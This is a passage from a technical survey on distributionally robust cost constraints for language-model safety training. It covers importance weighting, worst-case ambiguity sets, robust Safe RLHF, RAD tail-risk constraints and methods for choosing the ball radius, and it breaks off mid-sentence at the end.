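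The theorem concerns certifying an error limit together with a minimum share of answers, so a developer can still bound the expected cost of a fixed model. If no weight exceeds W, that cost is at most the CVaR at level 1/W. For W = 4 in the running example, this bound is 2.08%, the same as with the known target, because a 20% risky share is the worst mix the cap allows. For most other targets under the same cap, the bound would be higher than the actual expected cost.

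To make estimation possible, Liu, Qiao and colleagues assume that the weight is constant within each of K cells, which are groups of questions that the developer defines in advance. They compared several methods on a grid of 1,024 synthetic settings and repeated each setting at least 1,000 times.

| Method | Settings it certified at least once | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
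|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights with an error margin | 8 | 0 |
| Plug-in estimates, no guarantee | 1,024 | 662 |
| Worst case over possible weights | 0 | 0 |

Neither of the first two methods issued a false certificate, but estimating the weights made certification very rare. In one setting, the method with known weights certified every time with 16,384 examples, while the one with estimated weights needed 1,048,576. The methods also differ in other respects, so estimation does not account for the whole factor of 64. At about a million examples, the certification rate fell from 100% with four cells to 72% with eight and zero with 16 or more.

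Effective sample size was also a poor predictor of the number of examples needed. Across 640 synthetic cases from one family, the rank correlation between the two was 0.026. A measure that counted the squared weights of only the questions the system answered had a correlation of 0.936.

The test on real data moved from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The system had to answer 60% of the questions with at most 10% errors. Liu, Qiao and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times each with Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it refused to certify the system every time. Using the correct answers, they estimated that the models could have answered only about 5% and 21% of the questions, respectively, at a 10% error rate, so the refusals were justified. The plug-in method certified the Llama system in 99.9% of runs, although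 the actual error rate was 27.8%. However, the procedure had also refused almost everywhere on the synthetic grid, so it would probably have refused here even if the requirement had been achievable.

### How the weights fail

Weighting cannot account for prompts that P never produces. Suppose that 1% of deployed prompts use a new jailbreak to which the model always responds unsafely, and the other 99% follow the training mix. The true expected cost is 0.99 × 0.595% + 1%, or 1.59%. Every training prompt has a weight of 0.99, so the weighted estimate is 0.589% and the model appears to meet its 1% limit. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, because it is 100% whenever the weights are equal. The only sign in the weights is that they average 0.99 instead of 1, and rescaling removes it. Lin and colleagues state the overlap requirement and warn against applying results from technical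 manuals to Shakespeare's poetry. A developer can look for the problem by checking the classifier's scores on the deployment prompts, since a cluster with probabilities near 1 suggests a kind of prompt that training lacked.

A classifier that separates the two corpora perfectly causes the opposite problem. It gives every training prompt a near-zero probability of coming from deployment, so all the weights are tiny and rescaling magnifies small differences between them. Suppose ten of 4,000 training prompts have odds of 0.01 and the rest 0.00001. After rescaling, the ten prompts have 71% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 20.

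P and Q may overlap even if the classifier separates their samples perfectly. The classifier may have picked up a trait unrelated to harm, such as a template that an app adds to each message. It may also have too little data. A linear classifier on 768-dimensional embeddings can separate almost any two sets of prompts totalling 769 or fewer, even if both came from the same distribution. More data, stronger regularisation and a check on held-out prompts help with this. Coarser features such as topic or harm category also help, but they bring back the assumptions that come with using groups.

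Embeddings can hide a shift that matters, just as groups can. If the embedding does not separate the easier and harder risky prompts in the earlier example, all of them get a weight of 4 and the estimated cost is 2.08%. If the risky prompts in deployment are all the harder ones, which the model answers unsafely 16% of the time, the true cost is 3.28%. Liu, Qiao and colleagues built a synthetic shift of this type, in which the weights varied with the losses inside each cell. Their method could not detect the shift with estimated weights and issued false certificates, while the version with known weights remained valid.

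Developers often clip large weights at some maximum M to keep a few prompts from dominating. This lowers the variance but biases the estimate, and when costs cannot be negative the bias is always downward:

E_P[min(w, M) f] = E_Q[f] − E_P[max(w − M, 0) f]

In the running example, clipping the weights at 1.8 gives an estimate of 0.98%, so the model is judged to meet its 1% limit although its true cost is 2.08%. Rescaling the clipped weights to average 1 raises the estimate to 1.10%, still about half the true value. Clipping most affects the prompts that have become much more common since training, which are the reason for weighting.

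For costs between 0 and 1, a safe correction is to assume the worst about all the probability that clipping removed:

E_Q[f] ≤ E_P[min(w, M) f] + 1 − E_P[min(w, M)]

The same inequality covers prompts missing from P, since their probability is missing from the average weight too. In the jailbreak example it gives 0.589% + 1%, which is exactly the true cost. Clipping the weights at 1.8 raises the bound to 12%. The inequality also requires knowing the average weight to within a fraction of a percentage point, which is hard to get from a classifier.

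### One target or a set around it

A weighted constraint covers only the distribution that the developer sampled. If training uses up the whole limit at that mix, as it can with the ordinary constraint, any later rise in the share of risky prompts violates the constraint. An ambiguity set around P that contained the later mix would have prevented this, but the model would have been less helpful in the meantime.

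The two approaches can be combined by centring the set on the reweighted distribution Q̂(x) = ŵ(x)P(x), with the estimated weights ŵ rescaled to average 1. For a KL ball of radius ρ around Q̂, the dual formula becomes

sup over KL(Q ‖ Q̂) ≤ ρ of E_Q[f] = inf over η > 0 of { η log E_P[ŵ exp(f/η)] + ηρ }

The worst-case distribution now multiplies the probability of each training prompt by a factor proportional to ŵ(x) exp(f(x)/η). The estimated weight ŵ(x) shifts the training distribution towards the estimated deployment distribution, and the exponential accounts for a possible further shift towards prompts with higher cost f(x).

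Reweighting allows a smaller ball. A ball around the training distribution needs a radius of 0.0207 to include a mix with 10% risky prompts, while one around a reweighted distribution with 8% risky prompts needs only 0.0025. With just two kinds of prompt, this makes no difference to the constraint, because the worst case in both balls is the 10% mix, with a cost of 1.09%. When the risky prompts are split into an easier and a harder kind as before, the larger ball also allows a bigger shift towards the harder kind, so its worst-case cost is 1.17%, against 1.12% for the smaller ball. The gain is modest here but should grow with the variety of prompts, since a large ball around P includes many shifts that the deployment sample has made implausible.

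Sampling may show that deployed prompts are less risky than those in P. If only 2% of deployed prompts are risky, the model meets its limit throughout a KL ball of radius 0.069 around that mix, compared with a radius of 0.0143 around P.

The set can also account for errors in the weights. If P covers Q, the total variation distance between Q̂ and Q is half of E_P|ŵ − w|, so a total variation ball of that radius around Q̂ contains Q. A developer who can bound the average error of the weights therefore has a guarantee for Q without knowing Q exactly. An average error of 0.02 gives a radius of 0.01, which allows for 1% of the probability moving to the prompts with the highest cost. In the running example, this adds about 0.1 percentage points to the expected cost if the worst prompts are the known risky ones, and about one point if the model always answers some prompt unsafely.

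## Training a policy against the worst-case constraint

To train a model under the worst-case constraint, a developer can keep the Safe RLHF procedure and add a step that finds the most damaging weights for each batch of prompts. With a divergence ball of radius ρ, one pass of training looks like this:

1. Sample n prompts from P.
2. Generate several responses to each prompt with the current policy.
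3. Score every response for reward and cost. Average the costs for each prompt i to get an estimate f̂ᵢ of its prompt-level cost.
4. Find the weights qᵢ that maximise Σ qᵢ f̂ᵢ, subject to being non-negative, adding up to 1 and lying within ρ of equal weights. For a KL ball they are proportional to exp(f̂ᵢ/η), with η set so that the divergence equals ρ.
5. Update the policy to increase r − λ n qᵢ c on the responses to prompt i, minus the usual KL penalty.
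6. Raise λ if Σ qᵢ f̂ᵢ is above d, and lower it, though never below zero, if the sum is below d.

When the radius is zero, every n qᵢ equals 1 and the procedure is ordinary Safe RLHF. The procedure takes its multiplier from Dai and colleagues and its batch weights from Mandal and colleagues, who applied the weights to reward instead of cost.

In the running example, suppose the ball is just large enough to include a distribution with 20% risky prompts. The worst-case cost is 2.08%, which is above the limit, so λ rises. Under the ordinary constraint λ would fall, because the average cost of 0.595% is below the limit. The worst-case weights also shift the penalty towards risky prompts, as importance weights for that mix would.

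The policy update treats the weights as constants, although they depend on the policy. This is legitimate for small updates. The weights already maximise the cost, so a slight change in them has no first-order effect on it, and the gradient with fixed weights is the gradient of the worst-case cost. (If several sets of weights are equally bad, it is one of several valid subgradients.)

### Why the ideal problem is convex

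Suppose first that the developer could choose every response probability π(y|x) directly. For a fixed prompt distribution Q, the expected cost is

E_Q[f] = Σ Q(x) Σ π(y|x) c(x, y)

which is linear in those probabilities. If two policies meet the limit under every Q in the ambiguity set, so does any mixture of them, because its cost under each Q is an average of theirs. The permitted policies therefore form a convex set. The expected reward is also linear, and subtracting the KL penalty makes the objective concave, so any local optimum is a global one.

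If at least one policy has a worst-case cost strictly below d, a requirement known as Slater's condition, the Lagrange multiplier method finds the true optimum. The solution then has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λ w(x) c(x, y))/β)

where w(x) = Q\*(x)/P(x) and Q\* is a worst-case distribution for the optimal policy. The ordinary constraint puts one price λ on harm for all prompts, whereas the worst-case constraint has a price λw(x) that varies by prompt.

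The penalty on a prompt's cost can be zero, because the worst case under a likelihood cap or a total variation ball can give no weight to the prompts with the lowest costs. On those prompts the policy maximises reward without regard to the safety limit, and their costs may rise until the worst case gives them weight. The worst case in a KL ball always gives some weight to every prompt in P.

### What a neural network changes

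Training adjusts a network's parameters, and averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their response probabilities, so the problem is no longer convex in the parameters. Gradient steps can end at a local optimum, and the multiplier method may miss the best policy that meets the limit. The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a stronger penalty on risky requests can make it refuse harmless ones that look similar.

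*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that updating the policy and the multiplier simultaneously can fail to converge, even in very simple problems of this kind. Only the average over all steps converges, while the current policy may keep moving back and forth across the cost limit. The paper proposes "optimistic" updates, which use recent gradients to anticipate the next one, and gives convergence guarantees for them under an expected-cost constraint.

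Developers usually deploy the last checkpoint, so a guarantee about the average checkpoint is of limited use. They could instead keep several checkpoints and pick one at random for each conversation. By convexity, the worst-case cost of this mixture is at most the average of the checkpoints' worst-case costs. Testing the final model on held-out prompts is probably simpler, because the test doesn't depend on whether training converged.

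### Distributionally robust RLHF

Mandal and colleagues have tested the batch weights on language models, but without a cost constraint. Their algorithm gives more weight to responses with a low reward after the KL penalty. This can make the model less safe, because a refusal of a dangerous request often has a low helpfulness reward and a low cost. The extra weight would then push the model to be more forthcoming on that request, which weights based on cost would avoid.

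The theory covers a simplified setting in which rewards are bounded and linear in known features, and the policy is log-linear, meaning the logarithm of each response probability is linear in features up to a normalising term. It also assumes that the current policy overlaps sufficiently with the best one, and that a matrix measuring the policy's sensitivity to its parameters stays well away from singular. Under these conditions, the number of policy updates grows only with log(1/ε) for a target error ε, but each update needs a batch of order 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

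Two further conditions are hard to meet. Every prompt must have probability at least ν > 0 under P, and the required batch size grows as 1/ν², which is enormous for free text because each prompt is very unlikely. Every worst-case weight in a batch must also stay above a positive minimum. The paper's total variation ball generally violates this condition, because the worst case gives the best-scoring prompts zero weight. At a radius of 0.1, this happens in any batch of ten or more prompts unless scores are tied. The experiments also replace the analysed algorithm with PPO, scaling its reward signal by the weights.

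Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B this way on 5,000 items from a public preference dataset and evaluated it on two others, HHH-Alignment (comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (multi-turn questions).

| Training | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Robust, radius 0.1 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| Robust, radius 0.2 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Robust, radius 0.4 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
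| Robust, radius 0.6 | 67.9 | 59.4 |
| Robust, radius 0.8 | 66.7 | 59.6 |
| Robust, radius 1.0 | 66.4 | 59.6 |

The smallest radius improved on standard PPO by 1.2 and 1.7 points. Every other radius scored slightly below standard PPO on MT-Bench, and the HHH-Alignment results show no clear trend. The reinforcement-learning stage probably changed the model very little. At a radius of 1.0, each update puts all its weight on the worst response in the batch, and the reward model, trained at the same radius, scored 46.4% on a benchmark where the standard reward model scored 72.3%. The resulting policy still lost only half a point on HHH-Alignment.

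A robust version of DPO, trained on 400,000 items, beat standard DPO on MT-Bench at every radius, with a best score of 64.4 against 61.1. It also improved by up to 3.6 points on test data from the training source, so some of the gain may be unrelated to shifted prompts. On HHH-Alignment, its score rose 1.4 points at the best radius and fell 4.7 points at the largest.

None of this establishes a safety benefit. In a single run on another benchmark's safety questions, standard PPO scored 40.0 and the robust versions scored between 38.5 and 41.2.

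### One response per prompt

The batch weights introduce two errors of opposite sign. If the prompt-level costs were known exactly, a batch would on average understate the worst case, because each batch gets its own minimum over η in the dual formula, and the average of the minima cannot exceed the minimum of the average. Mandal and colleagues bound this bias by a term of order √(log n / n). Ignoring constants, reducing the bound to 0.1 percentage points for costs between 0 and 1 would take a batch of about 17 million prompts, though the true bias may be far smaller.

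The other error arises because their algorithm samples only one response per prompt, and the randomness of that sample makes the estimated worst case too high.

Suppose a developer applies the same method to cost in the running example, with batches of 128 prompts and a KL radius of 0.0143, at which the true worst case is exactly 1%. About 47% of batches contain no unsafe response, so the estimated worst case is zero and λ falls. When a batch contains one unsafe response, that response gets 3.4 times its normal weight, the estimate is 2.7%, and λ rises. The estimate averages about 1.7% over all batches, so training would push the model well below a limit it already meets. About one unsafe response in six comes from an ordinary prompt, and the extra weight then goes to the wrong kind of prompt.

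Drawing 16 responses per prompt would reduce this noise but require 16 times as much compute for generation. Another option is a critic, a network that many PPO implementations train to predict a response's expected score before the model has finished it. A critic trained to predict cost, evaluated at the end of the prompt, estimates f(x) directly. The critic's errors would then affect the weights, and they could be large on rare prompts. The problem is easier with named groups because the developer can average each group's cost over many batches.

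### Shifts in the middle of a conversation

So far, only the first prompt can shift. In a longer conversation, the user's later messages or tool results may also differ from those in training. Reinforcement-learning researchers model this kind of interaction as a Markov decision process. Here, the state is the text so far, the action is the model's next reply, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each user message or tool result that could follow.

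Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the transition probabilities vary within an ambiguity set. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that meet a safety constraint for all transition probabilities in the set. Two earlier methods estimated the worst-case values but updated the policy with an ordinary policy gradient, which is not in general the gradient of those values.

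The main complication is that reward and cost can have different worst cases. Suppose state A brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, state B brings neither, and λ is 1. An action leads to A or B, and the ambiguity set allows either. The worst reward is 0, in B, and the worst cost is 1, in A. The training objective, the Lagrangian, is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, although reward minus cost is 0 in both states. No single environment produces this value, so the developer cannot build one worst-case simulator and train on r − λc.

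For a single prompt this is harmless, because each prompt can have one weight for reward and another for cost, and the problem stays convex. Over several steps, the problem may not be convex. The usual proof that the multiplier method works for constrained reinforcement learning requires the set of visitation distributions, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action, to be convex. Wang and colleagues construct an example in which this set is not convex when each policy is evaluated under its own worst-case transitions. The usual proof therefore fails, but the example does not show that the multiplier method must fail.

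The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, with a small added term to stabilize the multiplier. Under smoothness assumptions, it comes within ε of a stationary point in O(1/ε⁴) steps. If the multiplier stays below a preset ceiling, the resulting policy exceeds the limit by at most 2ε. The tests used random decision problems and two small grid worlds, where up to 20% or 30% of each transition distribution could be arbitrary. The robust method met the worst-case constraint, while the non-robust method earned more reward by violating it.

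Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, restore the multiplier method by allowing mixed policies, which choose one deterministic policy at random for each episode. They define the worst-case value of a mixture as the average of its members' worst-case values. This makes the value linear in the mixing probabilities, so Slater's condition is enough for strong duality. Their algorithm finds the best policy for the current multiplier, adjusts the multiplier, and repeats until the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the optimum is small. It then returns a mixture of all the policies it found.

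Finding the best policy for a given multiplier remains difficult. Standard methods store one number for each state, its value if the agent acts well from there on, and choose the action that leads to the best numbers. In the example above, A and B both have a combined value of 0. An action that leads to A for certain is also worth 0, but an action that may lead to either is worth −1. The agent cannot tell from the stored numbers which action is better. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that no update rule of the standard type can both permit such step-by-step choices and converge to the correct combined value for every multiplier.

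They found one tractable exception, which requires two assumptions. A fixed share β of each transition can be arbitrary, and there is a fail state that the agent can never leave and that is the worst outcome for both the reward and the constraints. The worst cases for the reward and the constraints then coincide, and the robust problem becomes an ordinary one with the discount factor multiplied by 1 − β. In a car-racing simulator, they reduced the factor from 0.95 to 0.925 and 0.90, and the resulting policies stayed within their limits on slow driving and driving near the edge under more changes in engine power, inertia, braking and steering.

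### Which difficulties return for multi-turn agents

When only the opening request shifts, and users and tools still respond as they did in training, the whole conversation can be treated as a single response. The state includes the opening request, so the policy can still handle each request separately, and the ideal problem remains convex.

If the distribution of later messages can shift too, the reward and cost may have different worst cases at every turn, and the standard iterative methods no longer work. The fail-state exception is unlikely to help, because when a user abandons a conversation, both the reward and the harm stop, which is the worst outcome for helpfulness but nearly the best for safety.

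Pessimism also accumulates over a conversation. If 5% of the probability in each transition can be arbitrary, a conversation with ten transitions has a 40% chance of containing at least one worst-case message. A constraint that accounts for this may permit few useful answers. The worst case is also harder to estimate, because the training data contain no samples from the transitions that produce it.

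### RAD and the tail of the cost distribution

The closest published experiments on rare, severe costs use Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the method of Chittepu and colleagues that compares the cost distributions of the new and reference policies. If Q_π(u) is the cost at quantile u under policy π, the training constraint is

∫ w(u) max(Q_π₀(u) − Q_π(u), 0) du ≥ κ

Here w gives the weight on each quantile. Weight on the highest 10% alone corresponds to CVaR at level 0.1.

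Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on general instructions to obtain the reference policy. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate annotations for helpfulness and harmlessness. Since the reference policy's average cost was about zero, they set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a cost limit of −10 for comparison. On BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model judged 55% of the reference policy's responses safe and 93% of Safe RLHF's.

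The evaluation also used HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared each RAD version's responses with those of Safe RLHF and picked the less harmful response or declared a tie. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Quantile weights in RAD | Safe on BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
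| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Highest 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear increase | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang distortion | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power function | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential increase | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Five of the seven versions had a higher share of safe responses than Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, and five won more comparisons than they lost on HarmBench. The HarmBench lead exceeded the variation between runs only for the power and exponential weights. This is some evidence that emphasizing the tail helps with unfamiliar attacks. However, the comparisons are relative, so they do not show whether any of these models would meet a fixed limit on HarmBench.

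A policy can satisfy the constraint and still have a worse tail than the reference policy, because the constraint adds up improvements over the reference and ignores deteriorations. Suppose the reference cost is 0 at every quantile, and a new policy has a cost of −12 on 90% of its responses and 200 on the other 10%. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the policy satisfies the constraint with κ = 10. But its average cost has risen from 0 to 9.2, and its average over the worst 10% has risen from 0 to 200.

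Even with all the weight on the tail, a policy can satisfy the constraint while increasing CVaR. Suppose the reference cost is 20 throughout the worst 10%. The new policy lowers it to −5 in the milder half of that tail and raises it to 100 in the other half. The weighted improvement is 12.5, because cost increases count as zero, so the policy satisfies the constraint. But CVaR rises from 20 to 47.5. Lowering the 100 to 50 would not change the weighted improvement, because 50 is still worse than the reference.

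Chittepu and colleagues state that such cases can't occur if no quantile gets worse, because the chosen risk measure then falls by at least κ. Otherwise, it falls by at least κ minus the total weighted deterioration. They say that this deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this. In their experiments, every version improved on the reference policy by its own risk measure. A developer who wants a guarantee could limit the deteriorations separately or constrain CVaR directly.

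### What robustness costs

In the convex problem with multiplier λ, lowering d by a small amount ε reduces the best attainable objective by about λε. With a KL ball, increasing the radius by ε reduces that objective by about ληε, because the worst-case cost rises by η for each additional nat. If the worst-case constraint has slack, λ is zero and a slightly larger ball does not reduce the objective.

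Training against the worst-case constraint may make a model refuse more often. To meet the constraint when 20% of prompts are risky, the model in the running example has to lower its unsafe rate on those prompts from 10% to 4.6%. If it did this by refusing risky prompts at random, it would have to refuse 54% of them, and nine in ten of those refusals would replace a safe answer. A model that detects which of its answers would be unsafe could refuse far fewer prompts.

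There is little experimental evidence on helpfulness. When Chittepu and colleagues compared reward model scores, three versions of RAD, including CVaR, won less often against Safe RLHF, and the other four were about equal to it. They suggest that the loss of helpfulness may be acceptable in medical or legal uses. Their main results do not include a refusal rate, and a reward score is a poor substitute because it mixes refusals with differences in style and detail. A test such as XSTest, which includes safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, would measure needless refusals directly.

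The extra computation can be modest if the algorithm reuses responses it already has. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, adding chi-squared weights to spans of text lengthened a training run from 10 hours to 11 hours and 36 minutes, and KL weights took five minutes more. Generating several responses per prompt would probably add much more computation than solving for the weights.

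### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train a language model to keep its expected cost below a limit for every prompt distribution in a ball around P. Researchers have, however, tried extreme cases. Cat-DPO sets a separate safety constraint for each harm category, and Hounie and colleagues set one for each training example. The rectified method of Peng and colleagues is also extreme, because they prove that requiring the average of max(c, 0) to be zero is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. Their trained models did not reach zero.

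*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* trains a 70-million-parameter model on Safe RLHF data with a cost constraint and a worst-case objective. The worst case is over the multiplier rather than the prompt distribution, which is just another way to write the ordinary constraint. The reported result is that the training objective converges.

A useful experiment would compare the worst-case constraint with an ordinary constraint that has a stricter limit, since a stricter limit also creates a margin for shifts. In the running example, the two can be equivalent. A model with unsafe rates of 0.1% on ordinary prompts and 4.6% on risky ones has an average cost of 0.325% over P, so an ordinary limit of 0.325% could lead to the same policy. With more kinds of prompt, a model trained under the ordinary constraint might reach that average by improving on common prompts that were already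 fairly safe, while the worst-case weights would shift more of the training toward the prompts with the highest costs. The experiment would need to measure whether this reduces harm on shifted prompts at the same helpfulness and rate of needless refusals.

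## Setting the radius

The worst-case constraint depends on the radius chosen for the ball of prompt distributions. A ball that is too small leaves out shifts that happen, while one that is too large makes the model less helpful to guard against shifts that never happen. The right size also depends on whether the ball is meant to cover sampling error or a real change in the prompts.

### Sampling error and real change

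A developer who knows P only through a sample of n prompts needs a margin for an unlucky draw. Sanov's theorem, which Balsubramani (2026) reviews in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, gives the rate at which the chance of a misleading sample falls as n grows. If the prompts fall into K categories and P_n is the mix in the sample, a standard counting argument gives

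Prob[KL(P_n ‖ P) ≥ ρ] ≤ (n + 1)^K · exp(−nρ)

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives a sampling radius of

ρ = (K log(n + 1) + log(1/δ)) / n

With ten topics and δ = 0.1, this radius is 0.021 nats for 4,000 prompts and 0.0012 for 100,000. With 1,000 topics, even 100,000 prompts only bring it down to 0.115. (The theorem measures the divergence of the sample from P. A ball around the sample usually measures it the other way round, though the two are close when both are small.)

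A real change in prompts does not shrink as n grows. If the risky share in the running example rises from 5% to 9.1%, the divergence is 0.0143 nats however many training prompts the developer has collected. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, point out that p-values and confidence intervals measure only sampling uncertainty, while distributions also change between places and over time. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Conformal-DRO*, add that pooling data from many cases reveals only their average distribution. Even if the developer knew that average exactly, the distribution behind the next case would be uncertain.

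A radius tied to sample size therefore gives the least protection against shift to the developers with the most data. It is cleaner to handle sampling error with a confidence bound, as HC-RLHF does, and keep the radius for shift. Adding the two radii together is not valid for KL balls, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. (Wasserstein distance does, but its sampling radius depends heavily on the dimension of the embedding.)

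### Past changes, held-out sources and expert bounds

Past shifts are the most direct guide to future ones. A developer with a year of logs can sort the prompts by topic and compute how far the mix moved from one month to the next. The periods compared should be as far apart in time as the training data is from the prompts the model will face, so a model that stays in use for six months needs comparisons over at least six months.

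Suppose that the largest of 12 past changes took the risky share from 5% to 7%, a divergence of 0.0038 nats. If the next change is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the 13 is equally likely, it has about a 1 in 13 (8%) chance of being the largest. Reducing this chance to 1% would take 99 past changes, or more than eight years of monthly data. A launch in a new country or a new kind of attack also breaks the exchangeability assumption.

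If the logs cover too short a period, the developer can leave out one source of prompts, such as an app or a country, and treat it as the deployment distribution. Chen and colleagues checked their fairness bounds with both kinds of split on about 1.6 million US Census records. They trained income classifiers on one state and tested them on others, and trained classifiers on 2014 data and tested them on 2018 data from the same state. Inputs such as race and working hours shifted far more than the income label between states, but the label shifted more than any input within states over time. A radius measured between countries may therefore be a poor guide to next year's traffic in the same country.

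Experts can also set bounds when no deployment data exist. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, ask for a judgement about each feature separately and turn the answers into a Wasserstein ball. For a numerical feature, the expert gives a distance u and the probability p that the feature will move by no more than u. For a categorical feature with m possible values, the expert gives the probability p that the value will stay the same. The weights in the ground distance are then

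numerical: −log(1 − p)/u per unit

categorical: log(p(m − 1)/(1 − p)) per change

and the radius is −log θ, where θ = 1 means no robustness and values near 0 mean the most.

Suppose there are 10 languages and 14 topics, and an expert expects 95% of prompts to keep their language and 70% to keep their topic. The cost of changing a prompt's language is then 5.1, and the cost of changing its topic is 3.4. At θ = 0.1 the radius is 2.3, which is enough for 67% of the prompts to change topic, although the expert expected only 30% to. The smallest radius that covers the expert's forecast for both features is 1.3, which corresponds to θ = 0.28. The method therefore gives sensible relative costs, but θ determines the overall size of the ball.

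Sun and colleagues report that their calibrated models outperformed earlier robust models under distribution shift, even when the expert estimates were imprecise. They used tabular data with named features. For prompts, a ball defined by features such as language, topic or length would cover changes in those features, but not rewording that leaves them unchanged.

### The procedure in Robust Validation

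Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius from a single validation set. They reason that future data could shift at least as much as the data already vary, so they look for large subsets on which the predictor does badly. Their prediction sets contain every answer whose error score is below a threshold, and the procedure sets that threshold as follows:

1. Represent each input as a vector, and choose the smallest subset worth protecting, say a third of the data.
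2. Draw many random directions. In each direction, consider every slab, which is the set of inputs whose position along that direction lies between two cut-offs.
3. For a given threshold, find the slab in each direction that contains at least a third of the data and has the lowest coverage, meaning the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the right answer.
4. Raise the threshold until even the worst slab reaches the desired coverage in, say, 95% of the directions.
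5. Find the radius of the divergence ball whose worst case calls for the same threshold.

A faster version fits a regression on half of the data to predict the error score from the inputs. It then finds the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest and uses the other half of the data to set the threshold, considering only slabs in that direction.

To use the procedure for a cost constraint, a developer would replace coverage with average cost. In the running example, the worst third of the prompts contains all the risky ones, which make up 15% of it, and its average cost is 1.585%. A KL ball with this worst case has a radius of 0.070, so the model fails. If the developer protected only subsets of at least 55%, the radius would be 0.0143 and the model would just pass. The procedure thus replaces the choice of a radius with the choice of a subset size, which is easier to discuss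 but no less of a judgement. (This calculation assumes that some direction separates risky prompts from ordinary ones.)

The tests covered numerical data and images. In a simulation with ten features, Cauchois and colleagues moved the average of one feature by two standard deviations. Standard prediction sets lost coverage as the underlying model became less accurate, while the robust sets kept the desired 95% coverage over a fairly wide range.

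On the nine reweighted regression datasets, the researchers fixed the chi-squared radius at 0.01, roughly the median size of the shifts they had created. Average coverage stayed above the target on five of the datasets, even though the shifts there ranged from 0.02 to 3.65. A ball can therefore help against shifts much larger than its guarantee covers when they are not aimed at the model's errors. This test does not show that the procedure finds a good radius, because the researchers already knew the shifts when they chose it.

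The image tests are more informative. Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection methods. Standard prediction sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%. Choosing the radius with the procedure raised coverage on both without making the prediction sets much larger.

Cauchois and colleagues call their method well motivated but heuristic, and it would have more trouble with text. The error term in their theorem grows with the square root of the dimension. For 100,000 prompts with 768-dimensional embeddings and subsets containing a third of the prompts, the error term is about 0.5 with the constants set to 1, which is too large for the theorem to be useful when the limit is 1%. Searching along a few meaningful features, such as topic or time, would work better than using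 random directions.

### Calibrated ambiguity sets

Zhang and Zhu (2026) derive ambiguity sets that contain the true distribution with a stated probability. They suppose that each case has its own hidden distribution and that the decision maker sees only one outcome from each. They first use conformal prediction to build a region from past outcomes that the next outcome falls outside with probability at most γ. On average, then, the next hidden distribution puts at most γ of its probability outside the region. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it puts more than γ/α outside is at most α. The set of all distributions that put at most γ/α outside the region therefore contains the next one with probability at least 1 − α. The full method combines several regions of different sizes.

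For prompts, a case could be a customer. In the running example the average unsafe rate is 0.595%, so with α = 0.1 and ignoring sampling error, the next customer's rate is at most 5.95% with 90% probability. To lower this bound to the 1% limit, the average would have to be 0.1%. Most developers could get a tighter bound by estimating each customer's rate directly, since their logs contain many prompts from each one. Both approaches require future customers to be exchangeable with past ones, which is reasonable for steady growth of one product but not for users who adapt their attacks to the model.

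*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) argues that, without strong structural assumptions, one observation per context gives no distribution-free guarantee that the true distribution lies in a conformal ambiguity set. Zhang and Zhu avoid the problem by loosening the set from γ to γ/α and guaranteeing coverage only on average over cases.

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a model that predicts the distribution of a numerical outcome. They use held-out data to correct its systematic errors, then put a Wasserstein ball around the corrected distribution. For an outcome with range Δ, the radius is

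ρ = Δ · [ r_n + √(log(4/α)/(2m)) ]

where r_n bounds the error of the correction estimated from n held-out cases, and m is the number of simulated outcomes. The method needs independent held-out pairs of contexts and outcomes, and the outcome must be a single bounded number. A prompt is not a number, but the cost of a response can be. A developer could therefore supply pairs of prompts and costs, though the guarantee would then cover errors in predicting the cost of a given prompt and not a change in which prompts arrive.

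Both terms of the formula shrink to zero as the data grow, so it gives a sampling radius. Zhou and colleagues applied their method to ten years of power-outage records, where conditions change. There they too relied on past changes in practice, rescaling the radius each month to reach 90% coverage over the preceding 12 months.

### One radius for common and rare harms

A KL radius also limits how far the rate of any harm can rise. Let h be the probability of a harmful response under P and h′ the probability under Q. The policy is the same, so the distributions over prompt–response pairs differ by exactly KL(Q ‖ P). Sorting the pairs into harmful and harmless cannot increase the divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. Therefore

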